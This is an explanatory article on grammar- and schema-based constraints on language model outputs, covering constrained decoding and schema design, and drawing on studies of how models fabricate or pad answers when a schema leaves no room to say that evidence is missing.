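# Grammar-based and rule-based constraints on language model outputs

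## What an output constraint can and cannot guarantee

An output constraint is a developer's restriction on what a language model may return. Developers need these constraints because other software often reads the answer. A program that books meetings or issues refunds needs a date in the date field and a decision from a known list, not a paragraph of prose. The narrowest constraints fix only the form of an answer. Others check its content against written rules, require evidence for its claims, or send doubtful cases to a person. Only the constraint on form comes close to a guarantee, and it is easy to overestimate what it guarantees.

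Suppose a shop refunds an item if and only if the customer returns it unopened within 30 days. A support ticket records a purchase on 3 March and a return 25 days later, on 28 March, but not whether the customer opened the item. The right output is "insufficient evidence", because the refund now depends only on that missing fact. A language model may still return "approve", in the format that the shop's software expects.

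### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the context "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. A sampling step then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the model computes a fresh set. After "all", the word "the" gets 0.77. Repeating this produces a whole text, whose probability is the product of the steps:

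$$p(t_1t_2\cdots t_n)=p(t_1)\times p(t_2\mid t_1)\times\cdots\times p(t_n\mid t_1\cdots t_{n-1})$$

So the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

A prompt is just the start of the context. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a likely next token, followed by "Darwin", because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. The refund case works the same way. The policy and the ticket form the context, and the model gives "approve" whatever probability it has learned to give it after similar text. Sampling the next token involves no check of whether anyone opened the box.

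Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason to expect language models to produce fluent falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday in the form DD-MM, but only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers matched the requested format but were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

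Their argument turns writing into a sorting task. Mix error-free statements half and half with random plausible errors, and sort the mixture by the model's own probabilities, so that anything above a threshold counts as error-free. If this sorting goes wrong at the rate $s$, then the rate $g$ at which the model writes errors satisfies

$$g \geq 2s - r - \delta$$

Here $r$ is the number of possible error-free statements divided by the number of possible erroneous ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after the first stage of training. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so sorting right dates from wrong ones can hardly beat chance when the dates are absent from the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has completed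 only the first stage should get at least a fifth of them wrong.

A model can avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know," because it then makes no errors. Later training doesn't push models further toward this answer, which Kalai and colleagues blame on grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing never lowers a model's score.

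Sampling by itself does not test whether an output is supported by evidence. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) goes further, arguing that models track patterns in text and never truth, so their output is normally ungrounded. That is probably too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activations contain signals that predict whether its answers are accurate.

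### Regular expressions, grammars and schemas

To constrain form, a developer first has to describe the allowed strings. The simplest tool is a regular expression, a pattern that a program can check from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. For a date in the form DD-MM one might write

`[0-3][0-9]-[01][0-9]`

which means a digit from 0 to 3, any digit, a hyphen, a 0 or 1, and any digit. It accepts all three of the wrong birthdays. It also accepts 39-19, which isn't a date at all. A more careful pattern would exclude that one, but no pattern could single out the right birthday unless its author already knew it.

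Fixed memory is too little for brackets nested to any depth, since the checker has to keep count of how many are still open. A context-free grammar can handle them. A grammar is a finite set of rules that decides which strings are allowed, and it has four parts: placeholders (non-terminal symbols), the characters or tokens of the finished string (terminal symbols), rules for replacing placeholders, and a placeholder to start from. "Context-free" means that each rule replaces a single placeholder regardless of what stands around it. With one placeholder, S, and two rules,

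```
S → ( S )
S → x
```

the grammar generates x, (x), ((x)) and so on. It can never generate ((x), with its missing bracket.

Most developers write neither of these by hand. They write a JSON schema. JSON is a text format for data, built from named fields and their values, and the project behind the standard, JSON Schema (2022), describes a schema as a set of constraints for validating such data. For the refund desk a minimal one would be:

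```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {
      "enum": ["approve", "deny", "insufficient evidence"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This schema accepts `{"decision": "approve"}` and rejects `{"decision": "probably fine"}`. A model provider can convert the schema into a context-free grammar and use constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that could not lead to an allowed string.

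The technique is older than today's chatbots, and it grew up where a misplaced bracket is fatal. As *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) recounts, Yin and Neubig in 2017 had a model build the syntax tree of a program in place of a bare string of tokens. Scholak and colleagues followed in 2021 with PICARD, a module that parses a database query while the model is still writing it and holds the model to the query language's grammar. In the same year Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, constrained GPT-3 as it translated everyday requests into database queries. On calendar questions it reached 82% accuracy with the constraint and 68% without. (The constrained runs also searched over more candidate outputs, so the constraint may not deserve all of the credit.)

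Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, extended the idea to language tasks in general. They sketched grammars for 14 tasks and tested three. In one, the model had to extract facts from a text as subject, relation and object, using only names from the public knowledge base Wikidata. The grammar raised the LLaMA-33B model's F1 score from 17.5 to 36.0 out of 100. F1 combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of right facts that the model found. So a constraint on form can make answers more correct, at least where bad form was causing the errors. Yet about six in ten of the facts the constrained model extracted were still wrong, even though they all used real Wikidata names.

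Schema enforcement then became a commercial service. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced it that August. On the company's internal test of complicated schemas, its new GPT-4o model scored 93% with training alone and 100% after OpenAI added constrained decoding. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta in November 2025. By April 2026, schema-constrained JSON was a standard feature of the major providers' APIs, according to *Less Is More* (2026).

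Even the form of an output is not fully guaranteed. An answer can break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit halfway through. Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, adds that a value listed in the schema may appear with different capitalization, typically in a word that follows a space. A refund program that compares strings exactly could therefore fail to recognize "insufficient Evidence" as "insufficient evidence", the one answer that should stop the refund.

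### Valid, supported and correct

An answer is valid if it conforms to the grammar or schema, whatever its content. It is supported if it follows from the evidence the system received. It is correct if it matches the facts or, in a test, the reference answer.

On the refund ticket, "approve" is valid but unsupported. If a clerk later found the seal intact, the answer would be correct by luck but still unsupported. If the ticket also carried a clerk's note that the item came back unopened, "approve" would be supported. It would be supported but incorrect if the customer had in fact opened the box and resealed it neatly, and rereading the ticket would not reveal the mistake.

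An answer can also be correct without being valid. "There isn't enough here to decide" is the right reply to the original ticket, but a program that requires a JSON object can't use it. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports an extreme case in which small models, with plain prompting, solved a substantial share of mathematics problems but never gave a correct answer in valid JSON.

Researchers who study hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or unfaithful to its input, make a similar distinction between faithfulness and factuality. The unsupported "approve" would count as "baseless information" in the scheme used by *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's model, trained to detect 11 types of hallucination, did badly on two types of factual error (F1 scores of about 36 and 27), mainly because it lacked the background knowledge needed to detect them. This suggests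 that support is more practical to check automatically than correctness, because the system already has everything it needs to judge support, while correctness may depend on facts it wasn't given.

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured how often valid outputs were also correct on a task similar to the refund desk. The benchmark has 300 restaurant orders and a small menu, and the model must accept each order, ask for clarification or reject it on safety grounds. With the schema enforced, all four models tested returned valid objects every time, but the best, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders exactly right. The smallest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2.0% right and accepted almost every order that it should have rejected or questioned. When a customer asked for a classic burger with pineapple, which the menu doesn't offer, Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted the order instead of asking for clarification.

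Enforcing the schema did little to improve the content of the orders. GPT-OSS scored 81.3% with enforcement and 83.0% when the prompt only described the schema, a difference within the noise. Two of the smaller models made fewer unsafe acceptances under enforcement; for Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 13.3% to 8.3%. Li's scoring is harsh, since a missing default size counts as a failure, and GPT-OSS made no unsafe acceptances with the schema enforced. All four models are open and well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a leading model would perform. The pineapple example is more instructive, because a schema that listed every permitted topping could have blocked the word but could not have made the model ask the customer what to do instead.

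Downstream software may also fail to detect a wrong value in valid output. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries under an enforced schema. Every entry was valid, but 104 were wrong, all of them in the duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting came out as 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have booked without raising an error.

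A system can produce valid answers without consulting the evidence. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims against databases, puts the accuracy floor at 33% for a model that must output one of three labels, the score expected from random guessing. The refund schema also has three permitted values, and choosing among them at random would always satisfy it. OpenAI warned at launch that the values inside an object may be wrong, and Google advises developers in *Structured outputs* to plan for answers that are "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect".

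### Form, rules, evidence, escalation

Developers who want more than valid output have to add checks after the schema. Li recommends validating each order against the menu and the safety policy, and failing closed, which means not accepting an order if a required check fails or cannot run. Li also recommends a separate check on evidence and a way to refer orders to a person.

| Step | What it tests | What it is meant to secure |
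|---|---|---|
| Form | Whether the answer fits the grammar or schema | Validity |
| Rules | Whether the decision follows from the stated facts under the written policy | Support for the decision, if the stated facts are sound |
| Evidence | Whether each stated fact has a basis in the ticket | Support for the facts themselves |
| Escalation | Whether the case needs a stronger model, another check or a person | Correctness in cases that the other steps can't settle |

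Rules and evidence are easy to run together, and the refund ticket shows why they need separate checks. Suppose the schema also asks for the facts behind the decision, and the model returns this:

```
{"days_since_purchase": 25, "opened": false, "decision": "approve"}
```

The object has the right form. It also passes the rule check, a deterministic test of content against the policy, since 25 days is within 30 and the item is listed as unopened, so the shop owes a refund. The arithmetic and logic are correct, but nothing in the ticket supports the value `false`. An evidence gate, which rejects or downgrades a claim that lacks acceptable evidence, is the first step that could catch this. It still can't determine what happened to the box, so the shop also needs an escalation rule that sends the ticket to someone who can inspect the item or ask the customer.

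All of this assumes that the model was allowed to leave the question open. If `opened` accepts only true or false, and `decision` accepts only "approve" or "deny", the form check prevents the model from leaving either field undecided, even when that is the right answer.

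## Designing a schema that lets the model say it does not know

Suppose the refund desk decides to collect two more things: the words in the ticket that show whether the customer opened the item, and a list of defects to pass on to suppliers. A developer in a hurry might write this schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "days_since_purchase": { "type": "integer" },
    "opened": { "type": "boolean" },
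    "opened_quote": { "type": "string" },
    "defects": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": { "type": "string" },
      "minItems": 1
    },
    "decision": { "enum": ["approve", "deny"] }
  },
  "required": ["days_since_purchase", "opened", "opened_quote",
               "defects", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The ticket gives the two dates but mentions neither the seal nor any defect, so a truthful answer would fill in 25 days and leave the rest unanswered. The schema doesn't allow this because it requires a choice for `opened` and `decision`, a string for the quotation, and at least one defect. Constrained decoding also prevents the model from declining in another format.

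### Required, optional and nullable fields

A schema has several ways to handle a fact that may be missing. A required field must appear, an optional field may be absent, and a nullable field accepts null, JSON's marker for "no value". A field that is both required and nullable must appear but may be null.

dottxt's *Optional Fields*, a software vendor's guide to writing schemas, warns against both extremes. Requiring a value in every field makes the model invent the missing ones, while making every field optional leaves downstream code with nothing to rely on. The guide recommends a required core with optional extras.

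That is sensible, but an absent field is hard to interpret. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a dataset that a language model helped to extract from articles on cold spray, a metal-coating process. Some of the model's outputs lacked fields, either because the article never gave the information or because the model missed it. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for turning PDF documents into JSON, distinguishes null fields from absent ones when scoring answers. A null can also be a mistake, but the model had to write something for that field. The refund depends on `opened`, so that field should be required and nullable.

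On some services, this is the only way to leave a field empty. OpenAI currently makes developers list every field as required, and suggests allowing null as a substitute for an optional field. Its documentation gives a temperature unit as an example, in essence:

```
"unit": { "type": ["string", "null"], "enum": ["F", "C"] }
```

Under the JSON Schema standard, a value has to satisfy both `type` and `enum`, so a standard validator would reject null here because the `enum` list doesn't include it. OpenAI's enforcement may be more lenient, but a developer who validates the answer again downstream would need `"enum": ["F", "C", null]`.

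The developer can also drop the list of defects if nobody uses it, since it gives the model one more place to invent something. Very large schemas cause other problems. None of the six commercial models that Ferguson and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced any valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields. The last line of the refund schema, `"additionalProperties": false`, is worth keeping because it stops the model from adding fields that nobody requested. Benchmark scores may not reveal such additions. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model could add many spurious fields and still score well on the accuracy measures in *SO-Bench*, their test of extraction from images.

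### Closed lists and free text

A closed list of values (an `enum`) is the easiest kind of field for a program to read, but it forces the model to pick a listed value even when the answer is unknown. The list therefore needs an escape value that lets the model decline to answer, such as "insufficient evidence" for a ticket that doesn't settle the matter. "Other" doesn't serve this purpose, because it means that the ticket gives a reason missing from the list.

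Models also use catch-all values for cases that a better model would classify. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two OpenAI models assign reasons for admission, chosen from a list of 47, to 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. The small model, GPT-5.4-nano, placed 44.1% of its tags in catch-all categories, compared with 26.4% for the full GPT-5.4.

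An escape value also needs a definition that separates it from "no". Murin's schema had 17 further fields for facts such as whether the patient had a kidney injury, each with the values "yes", "no" and "not documented". "No" meant that the summary explicitly ruled the fact out, and "not documented" meant that the summary didn't mention it. Murin put the same schema into three differently worded prompts and compared the answers across 6,500 summaries. Of 24,523 disagreements, 1.9% were between "yes" and "no", while 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented". Murin had no human labels to show which answers were right, so the comparison measures only consistency.

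The refund desk depends on that distinction because the shop pays if `opened` is false, but somebody has to look at the box if it is null. The schema should therefore state that false requires an explicit statement in the ticket. Murin's schema already made this distinction, so a definition probably won't be enough, and the developer should also test the field on tickets that omit this information.

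A free-text field is less restrictive because the model can write "the ticket doesn't say" in it. A person will understand that, but a program may store it as if it were a quotation. Allowing null gives the program a single, unambiguous signal that the information is missing.

A better schema for the refund desk would be:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "days_since_purchase": {
      "type": ["integer", "null"],
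      "description": "Days from purchase to return.
                      null if either date is missing."
    },
    "opened": {
      "type": ["boolean", "null"],
      "description": "true or false only if the ticket says so.
                      null if the ticket is silent."
    },
    "opened_quote": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "The ticket's exact words on whether the
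                      customer opened the item. null if none."
    },
    "defects": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": { "type": "string" },
      "description": "Defects the customer reports.
                      Leave empty if there are none."
    },
    "decision": {
      "enum": ["approve", "deny", "insufficient evidence"],
      "description": "insufficient evidence if the outcome depends
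                      on a fact that the ticket does not give."
    }
  },
  "required": ["days_since_purchase", "opened", "opened_quote",
               "defects", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

(The longer descriptions run over several lines here for legibility; in a real file each must stay on one line.) The right answer to the original ticket is now valid:

```
{"days_since_purchase": 25, "opened": null, "opened_quote": null,
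 "defects": [], "decision": "insufficient evidence"}
```

A return after 45 days fails the policy whether or not the customer opened the item, so the right decision is "deny" even if `opened` is null. The description of `decision` is therefore narrower than "use this if anything is missing".

### The same question in prose and in JSON

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested whether models invent answers because a schema leaves them no alternative. The tests, run in July 2026, used questions that have no answer. The main set consists of 40 social-media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting. Any definite claim about the replies is an invention, so a script can score the JSON answers without a judge. Usman also included control posts with three real replies to check that a model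 doesn't decline everything.

Thirteen models answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON schema with an escape value in every field: "insufficient_evidence" for closed lists, and null for strings and arrays. The third was a JSON schema with no escape values, whose required fields included a closed list of sentiments, an array with a minimum count and a representative quotation. Usman put the schemas in the prompt without enforcing them, so a model could still reply in another form.

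Usman defines two metrics. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of answers under the required-field schema that give definite values for unanswerable fields. The escape utilization rate is one minus the fabrication rate under the schema with escape values, so a model that fabricates in 60% of those trials scores 40%.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
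| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
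| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of trials with a fabricated answer, on posts without reply text, in order of the prose rate. Each figure rests on 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Opus, which rest on 53.*

GPT-5.5 fabricated in 2% of prose trials, never when the schema offered escape values, and in every trial with required fields. Since it fabricated in only one of the two JSON formats, JSON itself can't be the cause. The required-field schema both removed the escape values and added a minimum count, so these totals don't separate the effects of the two changes.

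Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. That is a fair reading of GPT-5.5's results, but it can't explain most of the failures in the table. Nine of the thirteen models fabricated in at least 82% of prose trials, where they could simply have pointed out that there were no replies to read. The nine open models averaged 91% in prose, so required fields could add only nine points before reaching the ceiling. Sonnet's rate fell slightly, from 98% to 90%. Only GPT-5.5 went from almost never fabricating to always doing so. (The prose figures are also the softest in the study, because a language model scored them. A second judge agreed with it 93% of the time, but only moderately once chance agreement is taken out, with a kappa of 0.61.)

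In a second experiment, Usman gave GPT-5.5 details of 20 support tickets, such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. Again it fabricated in every trial with required fields, and in none with prose or escape values. With required fields, it filled in a customer sentiment for all 20 tickets and invented complaints for 3, but it never invented a quotation, writing "no quote available" in that field. The paper's abstract overstates these results when it describes GPT-5.5 quoting customers it never heard.

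The invented sentiments were also fairly mild. GPT-5.5 reported that a customer was "frustrated" when the ticket was high priority and recorded three earlier contacts. Nothing in the ticket establishes that, but a clerk who had to tick a box might have guessed the same. The experiment does show that a required closed list without an escape value makes a guess look like a recorded fact. The `decision` field in the first refund schema is a list of this kind, and a guess there costs money.

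Prompt instructions may not stop a model from fabricating values for required fields. In an earlier version of Usman's task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction had no effect on four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by returning nulls throughout, and Opus rarely fabricated with or without the instruction. Usman ran only ten trials per model here, but a team that moves a working prompt from prose to JSON should test it again.

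### Escape values that models leave unused

Adding escape values worked for GPT-5.5, which then fabricated in 0% of trials, and Opus, which did so in 9%. Seven of the nine open models still fabricated in at least 98% of trials, and Gemma 4 E4B fabricated more often than when answering in prose. Usman writes in the abstract that all nine open models ignored the escape values, but Gemma 4 26B had an escape utilization rate of 40%.

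Usman then ran five of the open models with constrained decoding. When the closed lists had no escape value, the models fabricated answers in 98% to 100% of trials. When the lists included "insufficient_evidence" and the other fields allowed null, they fabricated answers in all 200 trials. None of the five used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, in answers where they had already made up everything else.

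All 12 uses of the escape value came from two models, Qwen2.5 7B with nine and Llama 3.1 8B with three. The other three models never wrote it in any field. All five had also fabricated in at least 82% of prose trials. These results don't quite support Usman's argument that the models avoid the escape value wherever using it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that they seldom decline to answer when evidence is missing, whatever the format. Constrained decoding permits the escape value but doesn't make a model likely to choose it.

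An escape value is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and its effect depends on the model. Haiku had the most unexpected result, fabricating in 58% of trials with escape values and in none with required fields.

### Models that break the schema

Haiku's figure is 0% because it refused to fill in the schema in all 40 trials with required fields and wrote a prose explanation instead. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. On the support tickets, Haiku and Sonnet replied in prose every time, and Opus returned a JSON object of its own design with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the transcript was included, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so these refusals weren't blanket caution.

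A refusal is truthful, but a program that expects five named fields will treat it as an error. Usman calls this problem the "refusal tax." A refund desk that discards such replies loses the ticket, and one that retries until a reply parses may end up with the fabricated values that the model first declined to write. Opus's status object is easier to handle, provided the developer has written code to recognize it. Of the combinations Usman tested on the posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced neither fabrications nor broken formats.

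Constrained decoding would block these prose refusals, but Usman didn't test any of the four commercial models under it, so the study doesn't show whether Haiku would then fabricate or find another way to signal the problem. OpenAI's service returns refusals in a separate field outside the schema, but only those made on safety grounds. Its documentation warns that the model may hallucinate when the input doesn't fit the schema, and suggests telling it in the prompt to return empty values in that case.

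The results also don't carry over easily from one task to another. Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials but never made up anything about a customer. Usman suggests that models may learn in training that making up what one person said is more harmful than making up a crowd's mood, though the ticket schema also required a verbatim quotation, which made the missing evidence more obvious.

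No one seems to have published a retest of PhantomFill on newer commercial models, although OpenAI's documentation already recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects. Three Claude models each responded differently to the same schema, so a new model may not behave like the one it replaces.

### Minimum and maximum counts

The posts in Usman's test contain nothing that would answer the question. Real documents more often contain some of what the schema requires, but not enough. Barali and Paudel studied this case in *Padding to k* (October 2026). One of their documents is an email that makes a single request, for an estimate of how the recipient's working time is divided. They prompted Qwen3.5-9B for all the requests, with a schema that required at least three. It returned the real request, a sentence explaining that the estimate would be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

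The study uses 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements, medical case reports and passages from novels. Each contains zero to six items of the requested kind, according to lists the researchers checked by hand. Eight open models, from 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, extracted the items with and without a minimum count of 1, 3 or 5. Barali and Paudel registered their main comparisons before the full run.

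When documents contained fewer items than a minimum of 3 or 5, the models listed too many entries 34.5% of the time if the schema set no count, and 55.4% of the time if it stated the minimum without enforcing it. Because models often list too much anyway, the best comparison uses only documents for which a model had returned exactly the right number of entries without a count. Adding a minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, while adding a maximum did so for only 5.0%. When a document contained enough items, a minimum didn't lengthen the list at all. These comparisons give much firmer evidence of cause and effect than PhantomFill does for its open models.

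The prompt asked for all the requests in that email and the schema required at least three, so no truthful answer could satisfy both. Barali and Paudel decided in advance that the prompt should take precedence, because a developer writes one schema for all the documents before seeing any of them. Calling the extra entries a failure depends on that decision. One could object that the models were just obeying the schema, but that wouldn't change the measured difference in length.

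Six of the eight models clearly lengthened their lists. The exceptions were the two smallest, one of which often returned no readable list. Barali and Paudel also tested larger and newer open models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, on commercial hosting services, and all of them lengthened their lists. They tested no closed models. These may well behave differently, since GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of the 20 tickets.

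High minimums are rare. Of 9,542 real-world schemas examined, 0.3% required two or more entries in a list of strings or objects, but 7.7% required at least one. Even a minimum of one, which looks harmless for `defects` in the first refund schema, made models more likely to return items when there were none to find. On the 105 documents that contained no items, models returned something 34.9% of the time without a minimum, 42.3% when the schema stated a minimum of one, and 82.4% when the decoder enforced it.

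Padding is also hard to detect. When the schema stated a minimum but the decoder didn't enforce it, about 63% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, like the sign-off in the email. A source check, which keeps an entry only if its words occur in the document, removed almost all of the invented entries but let through 46.6% of the extra ones. At the refund desk, such a check would accept "returned 28 March" as a defect.

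### Partial remedies for padded lists

Barali and Paudel tried several ways to reduce the pressure. Each row below covers documents that contain fewer items than the 3 or 5 requested. The right-hand column gives the share of true items that the model missed.

| Condition | Lists with too many entries | True items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to" a number, in the prompt | 42.7% | 20.0% |
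| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum in the schema, with a line saying that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" permitted | 51.0% | 13.6% |

The most effective fix was a sentence telling the model to list all available items if the document contained fewer than the minimum. On average, this cancelled the effect of the minimum, but the models then missed more of the real items. It worked less well on some of the larger hosted models. Kimi K3, Qwen3-235B and both DeepSeek models still wrote longer lists than they did when given no count.

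Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum helped, but about half the lists were still too long. Ministral 3 14B padded 24.3% of its lists, and Qwen3.5-0.8B padded 89.6%. Results were better with the common minimum of one. On documents with no items, allowing "N/A" reduced the share of lists with a false entry to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum.

A maximum list length hardly changes how often a list is too long, but it makes models miss more real items. It is still useful where a runaway list would break something downstream. The one advantage of an enforced minimum is that models miss the fewest real items, so someone who plans to review every entry by hand might reasonably accept the padding.

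Many libraries respond to an invalid answer by sending it back to the model with the validation error. Barali and Paudel did this once for each list that fell short of the minimum. Of the lists that Qwen3.5-9B had to redo, 10.0% had too many entries before the retry and 69.0% afterwards. For Kimi K3, the share went up from 14.0% to 78.3%. This isn't surprising, because the error message repeats the minimum, but it means that a default retry can turn a correct short list into a wrong long one. Barali and Paudel didn't test an error message that also permits fewer items.

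Letting the model reason before answering didn't help either. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B padded 81% to 83% of its lists when the schema set a minimum length, up from 43% to 47%. In nearly nine out of ten padded answers, a phrase search found that the reasoning had already mentioned the shortage of items. Gemma 4 31B's padding rate rose much less, from 61.8% to 66.1%.

### A schema review checklist

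| Check | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Does every required closed list have an escape value? | Without one, GPT-5.5 filled in a sentiment for all 20 tickets that had no transcript; with one, it never did (Usman). |
| Does the schema define the escape value, and separate it from "no" and "other"? | 68.6% of disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented" (Murin). |
| Are the fields that decide the outcome required and nullable, rather than optional? | An absent field may mean a silent source or a model that missed the fact (*HUGO-CS*). |
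| If a closed list is nullable, is null among its values? | OpenAI's example leaves it out, and a standard validator would then reject null. |
| Can free-text fields be null? | GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" where a program would expect a quotation (Usman). |
| Does any list have a minimum count that the document might not meet? | A minimum raised the share of over-long lists from 34.5% to 55.4%, and to 90.1% when enforced (Barali and Paudel). |
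| If the minimum has to stay, does the prompt say that fewer is fine, and has someone counted the missed items? | The sentence cancelled the padding on average, but missed items rose from 17.0% to 24.3% (Barali and Paudel). |
| Does the software send short lists back with only the validation error? | Over-long lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0% among the answers that Qwen3.5-9B had to redo (Barali and Paudel). |
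| Does the program have a route for replies that break the schema? | Haiku refused the required-field schema in 40 of 40 trials (Usman). |
| Has someone tested the chosen model on real cases with the answer removed, and on the same cases with it present? | Seven of nine open models fabricated in at least 98% of trials despite the escape values (Usman). |

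## Enforcing the format by blocking tokens or by validating and retrying

The refund schema now allows a truthful answer, but software still has to make the model follow it. The software can block every token that would break the schema as the model writes, or it can check the finished reply and ask the model to try again if the check fails. Blocking gives a stronger guarantee, but only for the parts of a schema that the software can enforce, which vary a lot between products.

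### Constrained decoding on one field

Constrained decoding adds one component to the sampling loop, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) calls a completion engine. Neither the model nor the prompt has to change. The steps are:

1. Compile the schema into a parser, a program that reads text from left to right and keeps track of its place in the schema.
2. Find the tokens that keep the text completable, meaning that at least one allowed string begins with the text so far plus that token.
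3. Set the probability of every other token to zero and scale up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. Sample one of the remaining tokens.
5. Add it to the text, update the parser's state and go back to step 2, until the model picks the marker that ends the output.

In symbols, let $L$ be the set of allowed strings, $V$ the model's vocabulary, $x$ the text so far and $p$ the model's own probabilities. The permitted tokens are

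$$A(x)=\{v\in V : xvy\in L \text{ for some string } y\}$$

and the engine samples from

$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{p(v\mid x)}{\sum_{w\in A(x)}p(w\mid x)}\quad\text{for } v\in A(x)$$

with probability zero for everything else. The end marker counts as permitted only when $x$ is already a complete allowed string.

Suppose the model has filled in the other fields of the refund schema and has just written `"decision": "`. With invented probabilities and a very small vocabulary, the next step might look like this:

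| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `approve` | 0.40 | yes | 0.625 |
| `unclear` | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `insufficient` | 0.16 | yes | 0.250 |
| `deny` | 0.06 | yes | 0.094 |
| `den` | 0.02 | yes | 0.031 |
| all others | 0.06 | no | 0 |

The engine keeps the fragment `den` because `y` can still follow it, but blocks `unclear`, although it means nearly the same as the escape value. The probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 0.64, so the engine divides each of them by 0.64, which raises `approve` from 0.40 to 0.625. Blocking can therefore distort the content of an answer as well as fix its form.

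Suppose the sampler picks `insufficient`. The model might then assign a probability of 0.55 to ` information` and 0.40 to ` evidence`, but only ` evidence` completes a permitted value, so its probability becomes 1. The closing quotation mark, the closing brace and the end marker follow in the same way. When only one continuation is permitted, some engines write it without running the model.

### State machines, stacks and awkward tokens

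For the `decision` field, the parser can be a finite-state machine, which is a fixed set of states with labeled arrows between them. Reading "a" leads to a state where only "pprove" can complete the value, and reading "d" leads to one where only "eny" can. The current state is all the parser has to store. Any regular expression compiles into such a machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an engine can then test every token from every state in advance and store the results, so each generation step needs only a table lookup.

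Formats that can nest to any depth, such as the earlier grammar for x, (x), ((x)) and so on, need more memory than a fixed set of states provides. The engine therefore adds a stack, a list that gains an entry on top when a bracket opens and loses its top entry when one closes. A state machine with a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and it can handle any context-free grammar. The refund schema doesn't need a stack because its depth is fixed. OpenAI's launch announcement includes a schema that does need one, for a web page in which every element may contain more elements of the same kind.

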